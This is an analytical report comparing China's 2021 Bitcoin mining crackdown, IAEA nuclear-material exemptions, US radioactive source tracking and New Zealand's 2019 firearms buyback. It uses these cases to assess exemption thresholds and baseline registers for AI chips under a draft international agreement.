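Bitcoin mining is the work of maintaining the currency's payment record. Computers around the world compete to guess the answers to numerical puzzles, and the winners earn new coins. The network's combined guessing speed is called its hashrate. Mining machines run day and night, give off a lot of heat, and work as well in a back room as in a warehouse. The ban on them is the closest of the four cases to a chip declaration, because it involved scattered computing hardware and a capable state that controls the electricity grid.

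China's government called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in May 2021. Over the following weeks, provincial authorities ordered mines to close, and a national notice in September confirmed the policy. The ban set no minimum size below which miners were exempt.

The best data on the crackdown's effect come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' work and share the earnings, and a few pools tell the centre which countries their members connect from, judging by internet addresses. Cryptonewz (2020) reported that China had 65% of the world's hashrate when the centre launched its map in May 2020. The share was already falling sharply before the crackdown, as Michel Rauchs of the centre pointed out, and it stood at 46% in April 2021. According to the centre's *Methodology*, it dropped to almost zero in July and August, then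 jumped to more than 20% in September.

The centre considers the September figure strong evidence of underground mining, but doubts that so much mining could have returned within a month and suspects that some miners had concealed their location. The network's total speed, which anyone can estimate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, provides separate evidence. It fell by about half between mid-May and early July, roughly what one would expect if every machine in China had stopped. Most miners may have switched off in June, with many restarting during the summer without revealing where they were and some no longer hiding their location by September. That would explain both the September figure and the fall in speed, but nobody has the data to confirm it.

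Bitcoin mining used roughly 100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at the time, an average of about 11 gigawatts, so the hardware involved, a fifth of the total, would have drawn about 2 gigawatts. One to two million H100s, with their servers and cooling, would draw about as much. This estimate is loose because the top of Cambridge's range for Bitcoin's electricity use is about ten times the bottom, according to EPRINC, a US energy research foundation.

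The location data are weak too. The sample covered only 32 to 38% of the hashrate, and most of it came from pools that were once based in China. The sample shows persistently high shares for Germany and Ireland, where the centre knows of no significant mining. EPRINC cites a study that put 79% of mining in China in April 2020, 14 points more than Cambridge's map showed at about the same time. The centre's published sample ends in January 2022. Reuters, citing an industry index, reported in November 2025 that China still had about 14% of the world's hashrate.

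The centre explains that miners normally have a reason to connect to a nearby server, since delays reduce their income. It therefore expects concealment to distort its data mainly after a sudden shock. A chip agreement would be such a shock, so sales, rental and hosting records from before its announcement would probably be more reliable than later ones.

The centre also considered compiling a list of individual mining sites, which would have been much like a chip register. It rejected the idea because such a list would need constant monitoring, would be prone to omissions and could put operators' privacy at risk.

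In some respects chips would be harder to count than mining machines. A miner has to send results to a network to earn anything, so outsiders can look for that traffic, but a laboratory's chips can work without any outside connection. The mining network's total hashrate is also public, while nobody can observe the world's total AI computation.

The comparison with China's mining ban is too pessimistic in other respects. The ban made mining machines useless in China because they have no other purpose, while owners of small chip holdings could continue most of their ordinary work under an agreement. Miners also had a reason to keep going, since their machines earned money every hour. And China's government was mainly worried about financial speculation and energy use, so it may have enforced the ban less strictly than it would a security treaty.

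### Exempt nuclear material and the cap on a country's total

Nuclear safeguards begin with something very like a baseline declaration. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model text usually known as INFCIRC/153, requires a state to report all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The IAEA turns this initial report into an inventory and can send inspectors to verify it.

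A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small quantities. INFCIRC/153 limits the total that can be exempt in the whole country at any one time:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, including depleted uranium with an enrichment above 0.5%
- 20 tonnes of depleted uranium with an enrichment of 0.5% or less
- 20 tonnes of thorium

The IAEA's Board can raise these limits, but only for all states alike. The 1-kilogram limit uses a weighting, as the H100-equivalent does for chips, so that inspectors can add up materials that differ in how useful they are for weapons.

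| Material | Weight counted towards the limit | Amount that uses up the whole limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Actual weight | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | Weight × 0.9 | 1.1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% | Weight × 0.2 | 5 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4%, typical of reactor fuel | Weight × 5 × 0.04² | 125 kg |

The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed to make a nuclear weapon. The limit on all exempt plutonium in a country is an eighth of that, so someone who collected all of it would still not have enough. The MIRI draft limits only what each holder can have, which cannot give this assurance because the total grows with the number of holders.

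The national limit works because states must request exemptions, so the IAEA can keep a running total. US holders cannot apply themselves; under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, the government makes the request. Safeguards apply again if anyone is to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material. Similarly, the MIRI draft forbids owners to merge exempt chips into a larger cluster.

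A chip cap as protective as the plutonium limit would have to be low enough that a country's exempt chips combined could not complete a prohibited run in a useful time. The table shows how long pools of different sizes would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's prohibition level. It uses the draft's speed assumptions and Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from scattering, and ignores memory limits.

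| National cap on exempt chips (H100-equivalents) | Clusters of 16 | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 years |
| 160 | 10 | 4 months |
| 1,600 | 100 | 18 days |
| 16,000 | 1,000 | 3 days |

Small owners may hold about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of data-centre chips worldwide, so a country with 1% of them would have about 17,000. A cap of 160 would effectively abolish the exemption there. A cap of 20,000 would limit the pool's growth and give other states a figure to compare with sales records, but it would not prevent a prohibited run.

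Any cap on exempt chips requires counting them, which is the work the exemption was meant to avoid. A government could get the numbers from sellers instead of owners, though resale and scrapping would make the count less accurate over time. It would also need a rule for people who buy chips after the cap is reached, perhaps requiring them to register. Gaming cards would probably need separate treatment, because even a modest share of the world's stock of them would use up the cap.

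The IAEA's additional protocol contains a compromise that might suit chips. For uranium not yet pure enough to make into fuel, a state must list each location with more than 10 tonnes. For locations with between 1 and 10 tonnes, it reports only the national total, and only if that exceeds 10 tonnes. Similarly, the version published by the UK government (2024) requires the UK to report exports of less than 10 tonnes each once those to the same country total more than 10 tonnes. A chip agreement could ask each government for the combined size of all holdings between 1 and 16 H100-equivalents, without the owners' names. The government would still have to find the owners or estimate their number.

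### The small quantities protocol

States with almost no nuclear material can get a much wider exemption, the small quantities protocol. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia (2022), in *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols*, explain that under the original 1974 version, a state qualified if its whole stock was below the INFCIRC/153 limits and none of it was in a nuclear facility. The protocol then suspended the initial report and all inspections, which the IAEA would have used to check whether the state qualified. In practice, the IAEA accepted that a state was eligible unless the agency had information to the contrary.

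The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness. The revised protocol keeps the initial report and the right to inspect, and it requires a state to notify the agency when it decides to build a nuclear facility. But it applied only to states that agreed to it. In April 2022, 26 of the 96 states with an operating protocol still had the original version. At the end of June 2025, 13 of 99 did, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Saudi Arabia gave up the original version only in the year before that, although it had been building a research reactor for several years.

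The IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions for states that keep the original protocol. It announced that it had reached conclusions for 175 of 190 states for 2024, and that the other 15 all had the original protocol. In June 2026, the European Union was still urging the remaining states to change, in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*.

Most of these states probably have nothing to hide, but the IAEA cannot show it. Reports and inspections supply the vast majority of the information behind its conclusions, and the old protocol removes both. An exclusion threshold for chips has the same flaw if exempt owners report nothing and inspectors never visit them.

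Some governments may not know what is held in their countries. At the end of 2021, a quarter of the states with a protocol in force had not named a contact for safeguards. Mayhew and Pirnavskaia observe that preparing to adopt the new text makes governments look into what their companies and research institutes are doing. A small state might similarly declare that it has no covered chips without having checked.

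Nuclear material is easier to exempt safely than chips because few companies have any use for plutonium, while thousands could use a server full of H100s. The amount of plutonium needed for a weapon is also fairly stable, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given model.

### Radioactive sources below the tracking level

Hospitals and factories use radioactive sources to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and inspect welds. Regulators sort these sources into five categories by hazard, according to *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The categories are based on the smallest amount of radioactive material that could permanently injure someone who handled it.

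| Category | Amount relative to the smallest that could cause permanent injury | In the US national tracking system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times or more | Yes |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 times | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to 10 times | No |
| 4 and 5 | Unlikely to cause permanent injury | No |

The tracking system has run since January 2009. Owners must report each step, such as a sale or a disposal, by the end of the next business day. The NRC says the system tracks more than 77,000 sources from manufacture or import until disposal, export or decay. This is the most complete register of the four cases because each source is entered when it is made or imported, so nobody has to search for owners later. But it covers only categories 1 and 2, while the international code of conduct that the United States endorsed in 2003 also covers category 3.

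GAO has criticised the cut-off for two decades because radioactive sources below it can be dangerous in combination. In 2005, GAO reported on the Department of Energy's recovery of unwanted sources. Nearly all the recovery sites held sources that were individually too weak for the planned tracking system but together dangerous enough to justify collecting them. The department did not know how many more sources might need recovery.

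GAO reported in 2022 that its investigators bought category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two US vendors, though the NRC notes that a third order failed. GAO concluded that a buyer might be able to accumulate a category 2 quantity from several vendors, because the stricter controls apply only to larger purchases. It recommended that vendors confirm every category 3 buyer's licence with the regulator.

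The gap has been slow to close. GAO recommended in 2016 that category 3 sources be added to the tracking system. A later recommendation that the NRC assess tracking them was still open after the NRC replied in July 2024, according to GAO.

On paper, the MIRI draft handles accumulation better than the US system for radioactive sources, which tracks each source separately, because the draft counts all the chips in one place together. But US owners need a licence even for category 3 sources, so some regulator has their names, whereas exempt chip owners would need no licence. The US licence records are still fragmented, because 39 states license most sources themselves and only nine of them put their category 3 licences in the national database.

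Pooling chips also takes more work than pooling radioactive sources. The hazards of radioactive sources add up as soon as they are in the same room, but chips in different places contribute to a training run only if someone connects them and installs the right software. Inspectors therefore have a few more chances to notice pooling, though radiation detectors can find a source directly and no equivalent exists for a chip that is switched off.

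### New Zealand's firearms buyback

After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, New Zealand's Parliament passed a law on 11 April banning most semi-automatic firearms. The *Auditor-General's overview*, from the Office of the Auditor-General, explains that owners could hand in newly banned firearms and parts for compensation. They had until 20 December, after which possession could lead to up to five years in prison.

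Police had collected or modified 61,332 firearms by February 2020. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* compares this with police estimates that owners held between 54,910 and 240,000. The total is 112% of the low estimate and 26% of the high one, so the low estimate was too low, but the comparison shows little else. The auditors said they could not reach a conclusion on compliance. The questions in Newshub's *Two questions remain unanswered following gun buyback scheme* (2020) are how many banned firearms were left and whether the country was safer.

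The estimates were poor because New Zealand had licensed owners without recording most of their guns. The exception was military-style semi-automatics, which required a special endorsement on the owner's licence. Police had records of 15,037 of them. Owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were going through some other official process, so police could account for 95%. Even these records were unreliable, because police had at various times put the total between 13,175 and 15,037. That difference of 1,862 is more than twice the 817 firearms still unaccounted for.

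The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research told police that spending much more on the estimate would not make it reliable. Owners can alter many firearms in ways that change whether they meet the legal definition, and import categories do not match that definition. Gaming cards could cause the same problem in a chip register, since whether they count may depend on how people use them or how many are in one room.

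Dealers' claims were harder to process than private owners'. Of the 517 dealers' claims, 144 were still open in February 2020, including those of the larger businesses. Many small dealers had only basic records, which caused delays and led police to reject some claims. A company with 24 H100s may have better records, because each chip is so expensive, but the dealers' experience suggests that small firms may not be able to produce an accurate inventory quickly.

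In early December 2019, after a contractor made an unauthorised change to the scheme's information system, one user gained access to 436 people's records, including bank details for some of them. A chip register would contain the addresses of expensive equipment, and owners who doubted its security might be reluctant to sign up.

Firearms differ from chips in ways that affect how much compliance is enough. It is serious if 5% of a class of firearms goes undeclared, because a single rifle can kill. Missing 5% of small chip owners might be tolerable if their combined holdings were too small to support a prohibited run, since a single undeclared gaming card is harmless. New Zealand also had to satisfy only itself, not a rival state.

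### The unknown total, incentives and time

The table compares what officials could count in each case with what they could not.

| Case | What officials could count | What they could not count | How they judged completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China | Worldwide hashrate, and the apparent location of about a third of it | Machines still running in China | Researchers relied on internet addresses from mining pools |
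| Nuclear material under the original small quantities protocol | States with the protocol | Material in those states | The IAEA had no means of checking |
| US radioactive sources | More than 77,000 in categories 1 and 2 | Category 3 sources nationwide | Records from manufacture to disposal, for categories 1 and 2 only |
| Firearms in New Zealand | 61,332 collected or modified | Banned firearms in the country | Comparison with rough estimates, and with records for one class |

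The strongest evidence for the value of earlier records comes from New Zealand. In one scheme, over the same months, police could account for 95% of the class of banned firearms they already had on record, but could not tell whether a quarter or nearly all of the banned firearms overall had been handed in. The 95% may be partly due to owners knowing that police already had their names, so it would be risky to expect similar compliance from people who know that nobody has a record of their purchase.

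A declaration of data-centre chips would be easier to check than one of gaming cards, because server makers' sales records can supply a starting total for data-centre chips. Where the records are incomplete, comparing two lists could help estimate the total, but New Zealand's police had only one list of individual firearms, and it covered only one class of firearm.

The effects of penalties and payment are harder to separate. New Zealand used both, spending NZ$103 million on compensation, or about NZ$1,700 per firearm. Owners gave up only 8.7% of the firearms under the unpaid amnesty, so most participants were paid. This is consistent with payment mattering a great deal, but many of them might have complied without it to avoid prison. Newstalk ZB reported that administration cost nearly twice the estimate, and a government planning to buy chips from small owners should allow for such an overrun.

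China offered miners no general compensation and relied on closures and the threat of punishment. The network's speed halved, which suggests that this worked quickly on most of them, at least for a while. But many returned, and by then their reported locations were less reliable. Heavy penalties can reduce violations while making the remaining ones harder to count.

The IAEA could only persuade states or withhold a conclusion about them. In roughly the three years after April 2022, the agency went from warning that its conclusions were getting harder to draw to not drawing them at all, and the number of states with the old protocol fell from 26 to 13. Other pressures may have contributed to the fall, and the approach has limits, since 13 states still had the old protocol.

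China's crackdown took effect within weeks, but it closed mines without creating a register of them. New Zealand's buyback, the US tracking system and the revision of the small quantities protocol all took longer than the 120 days the MIRI draft allows for a baseline register. In the buyback, owners had just over eight months after the law passed, and dealers' claims continued after that. New Zealand then opened a registry of all firearms in June 2023 and gave existing licence holders until August 2028 to complete their entries. The US tracking system began operating more than five years after the US endorsed the international code, even though the owners already had licences. The revised small quantities protocol has taken more than 20 years because each state must accept it individually. A chip agreement that starts with a generous exemption and plans to add reporting duties later could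 face the same delay.
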